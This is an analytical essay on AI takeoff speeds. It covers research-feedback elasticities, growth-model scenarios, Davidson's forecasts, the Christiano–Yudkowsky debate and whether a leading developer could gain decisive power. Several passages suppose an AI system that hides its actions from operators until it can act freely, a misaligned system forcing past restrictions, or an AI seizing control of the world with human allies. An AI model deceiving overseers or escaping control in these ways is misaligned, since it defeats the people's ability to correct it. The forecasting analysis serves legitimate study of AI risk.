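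The papers that report an r around or above 1 are not all separate evidence. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) say their model draws heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. An earlier paper by Eth and Davidson, which argues that an explosion driven by software alone is plausible, also draws heavily on those estimates. Besiroglu also wrote *Estimating Idea Production* with two coauthors. If the shared estimates are wrong, the conclusions that depend on them may be wrong in the same direction.

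### The loop as a product of three numbers

An r of 1 or more matters most once AI can do the whole job of a researcher. To find out whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate by itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

Research effort here combines people, AI researchers and experiments. If the product is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining.

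They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score. Because a change in index points isn't a percentage change, they define capability as e raised to the power of the score. An elasticity of 6.5 then means that a 1% rise in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index.

The calculation has four steps:

1. The numbers of staff and of chips both roughly triple every year. Algorithmic efficiency also triples, according to an estimate from 2024. Since effort and efficiency grow at the same rate, the returns to research are 1.
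2. When researchers compare the index scores of different models with the computing power used to train them, 1% more computing power goes with about 0.065 more points. Assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips, the response of capability to efficiency is 6.5.
3. For the product to reach 1, the response of research effort must be 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must therefore increase research effort by about 15%.
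4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Engineers at Anthropic have reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using Claude. Since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4, the gain is about 9% per point.

Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The loop could then accelerate without more people or chips.

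At 9% per point, the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so a 1% rise in efficiency currently increases research effort by about 0.6%. If AI did all the research and the laboratory had enough experiments, the same rise would increase research effort by 1% and the product would equal r, as in the Jones model with full automation.

The product also gives a value for p, which is 0.8 if β is 0.5. Without any help from AI, p would be 0.5. AI would therefore already be speeding up research substantially, but progress would gradually slow in percentage terms if laboratories stopped adding people and chips.

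### How firm are the 9% and the 15%?

The fourfold productivity gain is probably the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from a survey of Anthropic's own engineers, in a document the company published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also doesn't quite match the 16 points, which separate two different models. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold. These are also self-reports, but an outside organisation collected them.

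Making staff 9% more productive also raises total research effort by less than 9%. If staff account for a third of research effort and computing for the rest, effort rises by only about 3%, and the product falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

On the other hand, an average over 16 points could hide a large recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to have risen, because early models did little to speed up research. Suppose the whole gain came in the last eight points:

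| Total gain in productivity | Gain per point over all 16 points | Gain per point if it all came in the last 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 4% |
| Twofold | 4% | 9% |
| Fourfold | 9% | 19% |

The gain in the bottom right-hand corner passes the 15% threshold. To get that result, we would have to accept both Anthropic's self-reported figure and an extreme assumption about timing, and ignore the difference between productive staff and total research effort. But the calculation shows that the loop could cross the threshold well before the average since 2025 reached 15%.

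The threshold itself depends on how quickly algorithms are improving. Published estimates differ widely, partly because some cover only pretraining and others the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year in each case, the estimates lead to these thresholds:

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
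|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| Threefold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 | 13% |
| Tenfold (whole process) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate of past progress, Anthropic's fourfold gain would put the loop above the threshold even if the gain were spread evenly. Disagreement over past progress is therefore enough to change the answer, whatever effect AI has on research now.

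The figure of 6.5 has smaller statistical problems, but it assumes that a better algorithm and a larger stock of chips are interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues found that the main algorithmic advances of the past decade improve efficiency more in larger training runs. If that is true of future advances, better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would add less than 0.065 points for each 1% gain in efficiency. If they added only half of that 0.065, the threshold would double to about 31%.

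### A check from the research budget

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the response of research effort without relying on self-reported productivity. It uses the fact that laboratories can get more AI labour either by using a better model or by running more copies of the old one. Two older studies imply that one extra point on the index is equivalent to 15–30% more computing power for running AI researchers.

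How much that adds to total research effort depends on how large a part AI researchers play in it. If a company spends its money sensibly, the share of its research budget that goes on running them is a rough measure of that part. If the share is 10%, an extra point would increase research effort by only 1.5–3%. To reach the 15% threshold, the share would have to be about half the budget at the upper end of the range and slightly more than the whole budget, which is impossible, at the lower end.

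No public figures exist for this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. This second method therefore also puts the loop below the threshold, probably by a wider margin than the survey does. However, the trade-off between better models and more copies comes from research published in 2023, and the two studies used different tasks and models. The trade-off may not hold for agents that can work for hours, because it might be that no number of copies of an older model could do the same job.

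The share could also be rising very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly matter to the growth model, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would bring the loop close to or past the threshold.

Such a rapid increase also makes the returns to research harder to estimate. Like the naive estimate for Stockfish, the calculation divides one growth rate by another on the assumption that both are steady. If AI labour has suddenly become a large part of research effort, effort has grown more than threefold a year, and the effect of the extra effort on algorithms may not have appeared yet.

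### Reports from inside the laboratories

Other recent indicators, nearly all published by AI companies about their own systems, suggest that AI is contributing more to research. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If research effort had also grown eightfold over the same 16 index points, it would have grown 14% per point. That is close to the threshold, but more lines of code don't necessarily mean more research, particularly when a machine can write them so easily.

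Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for models from 2025. This matters because choosing what to try next is one of the jobs that people were expected to keep longest. But we can't convert this into a percentage increase in research effort, because some of these decisions might save a month of work and others a few minutes.

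AI systems perform unevenly on tests of research skills. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with recent models, and report that AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem. The same systems have low success rates on complex debugging. If most projects require debugging, it could limit the overall gain even while optimisation scores keep rising.

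These reports make it hard to argue that the response of research effort to capability is still near zero. They don't show whether it has passed 15% per point, because all of these changes could occur at either 5% or 20%.

### Straight lines and exponential curves

We can't tell from a graph of AI progress which growth model is right unless we know what its scale means. For example, if Stockfish gained 99 Elo points every year, its rating would rise in a straight line (p = 0) while its efficiency doubled every year (p = 1).

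The Epoch Capabilities Index works in a similar way. If 1% more efficiency or computing power always adds 0.065 points, doubling either adds about 4.5 points. If a laboratory's algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and its training runs used four to five times as much computing power each year, its score would rise in a straight line by 16 to 18 points a year. Readers could interpret that line as steady improvement without any feedback, or call the same progress exponential.

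A bend in the line would be more informative. If the index began to climb faster each year, the growth rate of efficiency or computing power would probably be rising. But more investment in chips could cause the same bend. And a straight line wouldn't rule out strong feedback, since AI might be making up for the fact that ideas are getting harder to find.

Erdil and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing the scale. A measure suits the Jones model if exponential growth in research effort should eventually make it grow exponentially. Otherwise, researchers can take its logarithm or use it as an exponent, as Erdil and colleagues did with Elo. This is a sensible way to make the model usable, but it builds an assumption about how research works into the measurement, so the resulting curve isn't independent evidence for that assumption.

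The product of three elasticities avoids part of this problem, because capability is only an intermediate step. If Epoch multiplied every index score by ten, 1% more efficiency would add 0.65 points instead of 0.065, and each point would need to increase research effort by 1.5% instead of 15%. The condition would be the same, because it depends on how much research effort increases when efficiency rises, whichever capability scale we use.

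Algorithmic efficiency can be counted in copies of an AI researcher, but the number of copies may not be what people care about. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. If we measured output by intelligence instead, it would probably have grown much more slowly, which would lower r. But a more intelligent researcher might also be worth far more than an extra copy, which would raise r. We have very little data on the size of either effect.

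Time horizons bring a different difficulty, because a system can have an infinite time horizon and still fail often. METR defines a time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which an AI system's success rate drops to 50%. If a system completed 70% of one-hour tasks, 60% of ten-hour tasks, 55% of hundred-hour tasks and 52.5% of thousand-hour tasks, and the rate kept approaching 50% without reaching it, its time horizon would be infinite. Yet it would fail at nearly half of the long tasks, and the tasks might all be of one kind, such as programming.

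A time horizon that shoots up towards infinity could therefore mean only that a system has become somewhat more reliable at long tasks. The horizon could also grow faster than exponentially while the amount of useful research per day grew slowly. To use the horizon in a growth model, we would need to know how much extra research a longer one makes possible, which we still don't know.

### Could a measurement reveal a singularity?

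Even with a perfect measure of efficiency, we couldn't tell from the present growth rate whether efficiency would become infinite at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord writes the speed of progress as f(A), which can be any function of the current level, A. The time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is then

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Here, 1/f(A) is the time it takes to gain one more unit of A. The integral adds up these times for every level above the starting point, and there is a singularity if the total is finite. We can measure f(A) only at levels that AI has already reached, but whether there is a singularity depends on f(A) at all higher levels.

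Two of Ord's functions show how small the difference can be between growth with and without a singularity. If progress follows A·log A, there is no singularity, but raising the logarithm to any power greater than 1, such as 1.01, produces one. With an exponent of 1.01, progress is less than 3% faster when A reaches a million. Current estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so nobody could detect a difference that small.

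Fitting the growth equation can also produce a singularity that the actual process doesn't have. When the speed of progress is proportional to A·log A, a 1% rise in A increases that speed by (1 + 1/log A)%. When A is about 22,000, log A is 10, so a researcher would correctly measure an exponent of 1.1. If the researcher then treated that exponent as constant, the growth equation would predict a singularity after about 14 times the current doubling time. In the actual process, the exponent keeps falling towards 1 and A never becomes infinite.

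## How fast would takeoff be under each model?

Whether efficiency could ever become infinite matters less for takeoff than how long a large, finite gain would take. The integral that Ord uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* to find the date of a singularity also answers this question if it stops at a finite level. For the growth equation, with A starting at 1, the time to reach a level A is

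t = (A^(1−p) − 1)/((1−p)·c)

or ln A/c when p is exactly 1.

### Five paths from the same start

The table gives every growth model the same starting pace. With c at ln 2, or about 0.69 a year, A begins by growing at a rate that would double it in a year. The times are in years:

| Growth exponent p | First doubling | Tenfold gain | 1,000-fold gain | Million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strongly diminishing returns) | 1.20 | 6.2 | 88 | 2,900 |
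| 0.8 (mildly diminishing returns) | 1.07 | 4.2 | 21.5 | 107 |
| 1 (constant k, or capital with a constant return) | 1.00 | 3.3 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 (faster than exponential) | 0.93 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| 1.5 (much faster than exponential) | 0.85 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The first doubling takes between 10 and 14 months on all five paths, but the 1,000-fold gain takes about 32 times as long on the slowest path as on the fastest.

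It is therefore hard to tell from early data which path we are on. After one year, A has risen 1.8-fold when p is 0.5 and 2.3-fold when p is 1.5. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by far more than this, so measurement error would hide the gap. After two years the extremes are easier to tell apart, at 2.9-fold and 10.6-fold, but by then the fastest path is less than ten months from its 1,000-fold gain. The paths for 0.8 and 1.2 have reached only 3.4-fold and 5.1-fold, although the path for 0.8 will take four times as long to reach 1,000-fold.

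People use "fast" and "slow" for very different lengths of time. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. If we count a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency as a takeoff, the first two paths are slow on this scale and the other three are moderate. The 1,000-fold threshold is arbitrary, because nobody knows how much efficiency separates human-level AI from AI far beyond it.

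None of the models gives a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, and raising the exponent p would do little to change that. From this starting pace, p would have to be about 76 for the 1,000-fold gain to take a week. A takeoff that lasts days needs a much faster starting pace as well as acceleration.

### The jump, the acceleration and the ceiling

Takeoff could start faster if AI takes over research from people. If the AI researchers are more numerous or quicker than the people they replace, the constant c rises once, and every time in the table shrinks by the same factor. With a large enough jump, a loop with diminishing returns can take off faster than one that accelerates by itself. For example, after a tenfold jump, the 1,000-fold gain takes about 2.2 years when p is 0.8, compared with 2.8 years when p is 1.5 and there is no jump.

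Ord thinks a steady tenfold speed-up, which would deliver a decade of human-only progress each year without changing the curve's shape, would be enough to create many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion. Capabilities could advance too fast for safety research and society to keep up, and each new model could be so far ahead of the last that people would have no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate capability.

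In the Jones model with λ at 0.6, a tenfold jump through extra labour alone takes 46 times as much research labour. The jump may also be gradual. If AI takes over the work task by task for five years, the growth rate can rise throughout those years even when p is below 1. An observer could easily mistake this one-off gain for acceleration that will continue.

The acceleration matters more when the efficiency ceiling is further away. If AI systems can become only ten times as efficient before they reach it, the slowest path in the table takes about three times as long as the fastest. If they can become a million times as efficient, it takes a thousand times as long. Burtsev's scenarios also diverge widely below a shared ceiling.

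The ceiling is hard to see from below. Suppose growth would be exponential but for a ceiling at 1,000, and the growth rate falls in proportion to the room that remains:

dA/dt = ln 2·A·(1 − A/1,000)

When A reaches 100, it has completed two-thirds of the doublings between 1 and the ceiling but is less than two months behind the path without a ceiling. At 500 it is only a year behind. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to turn rapid growth into an S-shape like this long before any singularity, but they say nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for automated AI research.

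### Davidson's forecast of 2023

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was an early attempt to put numbers on these quantities. In his forecast, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and ends when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the switch would be profitable and that an organisation could make it within a year if it prioritised doing so. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of all the people who do those tasks.

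Davidson's model is built around effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms that use it. His best guess is that training AI that can do all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of tasks. He then simulates how quickly developers would cross this gap as they spend more and as AI speeds up research on software and chips. In the simulation, this help from AI shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

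Conditional on AI reaching the 100% mark by 2100, he gave these probabilities and described them as far from robust:

| Length of takeoff | Starting from 20% of tasks in the whole economy | Starting from 20% of tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The right-hand column shows a slower takeoff because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research first. By the time AI could do 20% of the work in the economy, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding it up.

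Effective compute has to grow about 22-fold a year to cross a 10,000-fold gap in three years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it has recently grown roughly tenfold a year through better chips, more investment and better algorithms. At that pace, a developer would cross the gap in four years without any acceleration. So a takeoff of a few years doesn't require a loop above the threshold, if spending keeps rising and the gap is as small as Davidson thought.

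Davidson's estimate of a 10,000-fold gap is largely guesswork. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and he reckoned that a comparable step in AI might take only ten times as much training compute. But AI may be so much better at some tasks than at others that it can do 20% of them long before it can do the rest. He chose 10,000 by weighing considerations like these, and a higher or lower figure would change the predicted speed of takeoff a great deal.

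The forecast also depends on how hard human-level AI is to train. Davidson's central assumption was that training would take 10^36 calculations with 2020 algorithms. If the figure were 10^31, he would raise the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 25% to about 40%. Companies still have more room to multiply their spending quickly when training takes less computing power, for example by using a larger share of the world's chips. These inputs are dated, since Davidson thought at the time that AI couldn't readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks.

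### Davidson and Houlden's forecast of 2025

Davidson and Houlden's later model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, leaves out growth in chips and begins when AI has fully automated AI research. Its inputs correspond to the three sources of speed: how much faster software improves once AI takes over the research, the returns to further research, and how far software is from its limits. Because all three are uncertain, they run the model many times with randomly chosen values. They estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth.

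The years in this forecast are years of total progress at recent rates, from chips and algorithms together, and software alone has to match them. At the tenfold annual rate that Genewein and colleagues give, three years of progress is a 1,000-fold gain and ten years is a gain of ten billion. Suppose efficiency was tripling every year before AI took over. The growth equation then shows how large a jump in pace it takes to fit each gain into one year:

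| Growth exponent p | Jump needed for three years' progress | Jump needed for ten years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 times | 180,000 times |
| 0.8 | 14 times | 450 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 21 times |
| 1.2 | 3.4 times | 4.5 times |
| 1.5 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |

When p is below 1, no plausible jump produces ten years' progress in one year. When p is well above 1, a process that produces three years' progress in one year will nearly always go on to produce ten, unless it reaches a ceiling or its generations can't get any shorter. Whether the explosion is large or extraordinary then depends largely on the distance to the ceiling.

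It is also the input with the least evidence. In a comment thread on the paper, Davidson says he asked various people how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the results. He accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on dramatic explosions. It would presumably also make small ones more likely if it extended downwards.

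### A "slow" takeoff can be hyperbolic

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, with an eight-year doubling likewise coming before a two-year one. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version. He therefore expects somebody to build very powerful AI before anybody builds incredibly powerful AI, and the earlier system would already transform the economy.

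The definition allows growth much faster than exponential and doesn't specify how long takeoff lasts. Davidson interprets it using the ratio of each doubling time to the next, and calls a takeoff slow if the ratios are 2 or less and fast if they reach 4. In the growth equation this ratio is 2^(p−1), so if world output followed the equation from today's slow pace, Christiano's condition would hold for any p up to 3.

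If the exponent p were 2, output would become infinite only four years after the four-year doubling ended, but Christiano would still call the takeoff slow. A higher exponent would also give people less warning. The first one-year doubling would begin about six years after the four-year doubling ended if p were 1.5, two years after if p were 2, and immediately if p were 3.

Historical growth partly supports ratios in this range. In the figures Davidson compiled, each of the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 was between two and three times as fast as the one before. The ratios since 1913 have all been below 2, and one doubling took longer than the one before it. The ratio may have exceeded 4 around the agricultural revolution. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was about 2, which matches the exponent von Foerster fitted to world population. Davidson expected a couple of ratios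 of 3 or 4 before they settled below 2, but he put the chance of one above 8 at more than 20%.

The term "slow takeoff" is misleading because, for a given date of superintelligence, a slower takeoff means that AI changes the world sooner, as weaker systems have large effects along the way. If the computing power required for human-level AI is fixed, a faster takeoff also makes human-level AI arrive later, because earlier systems do less to help develop it.

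A smooth curve can also be very steep. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than those a millimetre away.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about

Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. In his 2021 reply to *Takeoff speeds*, he didn't defend the view Christiano attributed to its opponents, that growth would leap from 3% a year to 3,000%.

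Yudkowsky argues that, as with the forerunners of the first critical pile, a precursor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain but haven't built even part of a space programme. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers work hard to make each AI system useful and will exploit whatever it can do. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case still shows that a small design change can hugely increase generality.

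Both replies seem right but incomplete. Christiano explains why we shouldn't expect AI to repeat the leap from chimpanzee to human on the same schedule, but he doesn't rule out such a leap in the underlying technology. Yudkowsky shows that one is possible, but not that developers will come across it before less general systems have changed the world.

Yudkowsky also objects that economic growth may not reflect what AI can do. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. An AI system that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators might behave well because it expects to be caught if it doesn't, then act very differently once it can hide all of them. In that case, even a smooth rise in ability would produce an abrupt change in behaviour.

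Davidson separates "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI systems improve, from "impact takeoff", how quickly they change the world. Regulation, caution and shortages of equipment can delay the impact for years after the capabilities exist. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold, or two doublings, if machines, buildings and the level of technology stay the same. But if companies hold AI back until it is very advanced, or a misaligned system forces its way past the restrictions, the impact can be more sudden than the improvement in capabilities.

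Christiano's test is therefore a poor way to choose between growth models. Suppose efficiency grew with p = 0.8, but laws kept AI out of most jobs until it could do all of them. World output could then double in a year without first doubling over four years, which would count as a fast takeoff even though the research loop had diminishing returns.

### What warning each model gives

Warning time matters mostly because people can use it to find and fix faults. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, ways of getting a language model to ignore its restrictions. Developers now patch them in the next version. In a fast takeoff they might have to patch every one before release, because the system could soon become too powerful to modify safely. Davidson adds that the most useful research is probably on systems similar to the dangerous ones, and that a fast takeoff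 leaves little time for it.

Suppose a company releases a model every six months. On the exponential path in the first table, it releases about 20 models before efficiency has risen 1,000-fold. When p is 1.5, it releases five. The fourth is about 11 times as efficient as the starting model and the fifth 56 times. Efficiency reaches 1,000 times its starting level less than four months after the fifth release.

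Shrinking doubling times are the warning sign of faster-than-exponential growth. In the growth equation, the current doubling time changes by (1−p)·ln 2 years each year, whatever the value of c. It falls by about seven weeks a year when p is 1.2 and by 18 weeks when p is 1.5. It rises by the same amounts when p is 0.8 and 0.5. If p is constant and above 1, the doubling time falls towards zero in a straight line, like the quantity Fermi plotted to find his critical layer.

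Published estimates of algorithmic progress correspond to doubling times from under four months to about 20 months, so comparing them would not reveal a seven-week change. Repeating the same measurement every year would work better, because constant errors cancel out. However, doubling times also shorten as the stock of chips grows and as AI gradually takes over research.

A chain reaction gives warning before it reaches the threshold, provided that k rises without jumps. Suppose k starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 a year, slowly enough for output to keep up. AI then multiplies what human researchers achieve by five after three years and by ten after four, and k reaches the threshold of 1 after five. Each time the multiple doubles, the warning gets stronger, but the time left to act on it halves.

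If capital is reinvested at a constant return, the growth rate stays constant, so there is no acceleration to detect. The loop's pace is already visible, as is part of its cause where customers supply the money. The risk is underestimating how much growth a constant rate produces. An efficiency that doubles every year rises about as much in the tenth year as in the previous nine combined.

Diminishing returns are the most reassuring model once people are out of the loop, because percentage growth is fastest at the start. The model isn't reassuring before then. If AI takes over research all at once and brings a tenfold jump, progress goes straight to its highest percentage rate. Earlier growth in efficiency would give no sign of this, so any warning would have to come from tests of how much of a researcher's job AI can already do.

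## Does the leading developer win everything?

Rival AI developers work on similar problems with similar tools, so a takeoff that is fast for one may be fast for all. If they follow the same growth curve and share nothing, the growth exponent, p, determines whether a small lead fades, persists or becomes overwhelming. In practice, they copy one another, trade, and own different amounts of computing power.

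### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow dA/dt = c·A^p from a starting level of 1, with the second always three months behind the first. At any moment, the leader is ahead by the amount it grew in the last three months. In percentage terms, this lead shrinks over time if percentage growth is slowing and widens if percentage growth is speeding up.

Let L be the lead in years. Since A^(1−p) changes at the constant speed (1−p)·c, the follower's value of it always differs from the leader's by (1−p)·c·L. If A is the leader's efficiency, the leader is ahead by a factor of

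[1 − (1−p)·c·L·A^(p−1)]^(−1/(1−p))

or e^(c·L) when p is exactly 1. With c at ln 2 a year and L at a quarter of a year, the leader is about 1.2 times as efficient as its rival when the rival sets out. The table gives the ratio later on:

| Growth exponent p | After the leader's tenfold gain | After its 1,000-fold gain | After its million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.006 | 1.0002 |
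| 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 14 | 7,700 |

The ratio shrinks if p is below 1, stays the same if p equals 1, and grows if p is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use the same threshold to separate growth that fizzles out from growth that accelerates.

The absolute gap can widen even while the ratio shrinks. When p is 0.5, the leader is 0.2 units ahead at the start and 5.5 units ahead when its efficiency reaches 1,000. The wider gap matters if power depends on the absolute difference, but a rival with 99% of the leader's efficiency can probably do nearly everything the leader can.

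When p is 1.5, the ratio stays below 2 for the first 2.3 years and then passes 10 within another six months. A close race today is therefore weak evidence that the race will stay close.

The follower is never more than three months behind, however large the ratio between the two developers' efficiencies becomes. With p at 1.5, the follower's efficiency is about 130 when the leader's reaches a million, but the follower also reaches a million three months later. To win everything, the leader must use those three months to do something the follower can't undo, such as disabling the follower's computers.

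Models also arrive in generations instead of improving continuously. If each generation takes three months, a developer with a three-month lead is one generation ahead, and the ratio between the leader and the follower is the gain from one generation. This would be 1.2 if each model is 20% more efficient than the last, or 10 if each brings a tenfold gain.

### Unequal chips and a shared ceiling

A developer with more computing power has a higher c, so it follows a faster growth curve rather than just being further along the same one. In the slower example of the Jones model, p is 0.8 and doubling the stock of chips makes progress about 1.5 times as fast at any given efficiency. Suppose two developers start with equal efficiency, but one has twice as many chips, and the one with fewer chips is initially on course to double its efficiency in a year. The developer with more chips is 2.6 times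 as efficient as the other after five years and five times as efficient after 20, and the ratio approaches 8 over time.

Diminishing returns therefore shrink a head start over time, but not a lasting advantage in chips. If p is 1.1 instead, as in the faster example, the same advantage in chips makes the leader about 24 times as efficient after five years.

A ceiling on efficiency helps the follower, because the leader can't improve beyond it. Suppose p is 1.5. Without a ceiling, the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's would keep growing. If efficiency can't rise above 1,000, the leader is 14 times as efficient as the follower when it reaches that limit, but the follower reaches half the leader's level 11 weeks later and catches up within three months. In total, the leader is more than twice as efficient for less than nine months.

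### When a lead becomes power

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. A company, state or AI system has one if it is far enough ahead of everyone else, in technology and in other ways, to take over the world. Whoever has this advantage might still be too cautious or too principled to use it.

*The polarity problem draft* calls an outcome "unipolar" if one AI system controls the future and "multipolar" if several share control. It suggests, as a natural first thought, that a unipolar outcome is likely if the first powerful system gains power quickly compared with the time until the next one appears. In the growth equation, this means comparing the lead, L, with the doubling time. A three-month lead is only a quarter of a doubling if doublings take a year, but about 13 doublings if they take a week.

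A large advantage in efficiency does not necessarily give a developer power over the rest of the world. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano considers a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. At 10,000 times, equivalent to $10 trillion, it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. AI companies have since become much larger, and one that spent $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion.

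Another participant objected that a project doesn't need most of the world's output. It could concentrate on something narrower, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others produce. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that a state was more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than to let it steal the world's. He did see a danger if the value of resources changed suddenly. If AI research became far more important than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might have 90% of what mattered.

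The group also argued about historical examples such as Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men, though with help from local allies and from diseases to which the Spanish were immune. Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied years later that an AI system could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. This seems a fair answer, but it makes the size of a technological lead a weaker guide to who would win, because the outcome depends on the divisions among everyone else.

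### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake in it

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He assumed that AI would transform the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo argues from military history. For much of the past, a 30-year lead in technology probably wasn't enough to conquer the world, but he thinks it was enough during and after the Industrial Revolution, when a new type of warship could make whole fleets obsolete within a decade. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required may shrink by the same factor, to between about four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads that long, and he thought one of them might keep its lead for the few years that takeoff would last.

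No country won everything in the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo argues that this was because spies and competitors had decades to steal ideas from an entire economy, whereas an AI company could keep its ideas within one organisation for a few years.

He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He imagines projects that discover ideas at a rate proportional to the number they already have access to, and that either publish each idea or hoard it. If every project hoards everything, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. Similarly, if two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

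But suppose only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own research, and the other 90% come from public discoveries that its rival can also use. Kokotajlo compares the public discoveries to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The gap in ideas still grows slightly, but the lead in time becomes much shorter.

We can put numbers on this. Public ideas reach both projects, so the gap between them grows only through their private research. If a share s of the leader's new ideas is private, the gap grows in proportion to A^s while the leader's total grows in proportion to A. The table shows the result if the leader begins three months ahead, doubles its stock of ideas every year and continues until it has 1,000 times as many:

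| Share of the leader's new ideas from its own research | Growth in the gap in ideas | Lead in time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000-fold | 3 months |
| 90% | 500-fold | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 32-fold | under 3 days |
| 10% | 2-fold | 4 hours |

The last two leads are unrealistically short because the model assumes that public ideas reach everyone at once. If they took a month to reach the follower, its lag would approach one month and stay there, whatever the share of private research. So how fast ideas spread determines the lead in time, and the growth exponent determines how large an advantage that lead gives. With p at 1.5 and after a 1,000-fold gain, cutting the lead from three months to one reduces the leader's advantage from 14 times to 3.7 times.

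Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century. He still thought a corporation could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. His simple model supports this only if the corporation's rivals also keep most of their ideas private. If 30% of research were private and the rest public, a three-month lead would shrink to less than a day.

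A commenter asked whether a developer's ability to dominate depends on its lead in ideas rather than its lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a better model could be built on that assumption. If so, even a lead that shrinks to a few days could be dangerous, provided a few days' worth of ideas were enough to make a new weapon.

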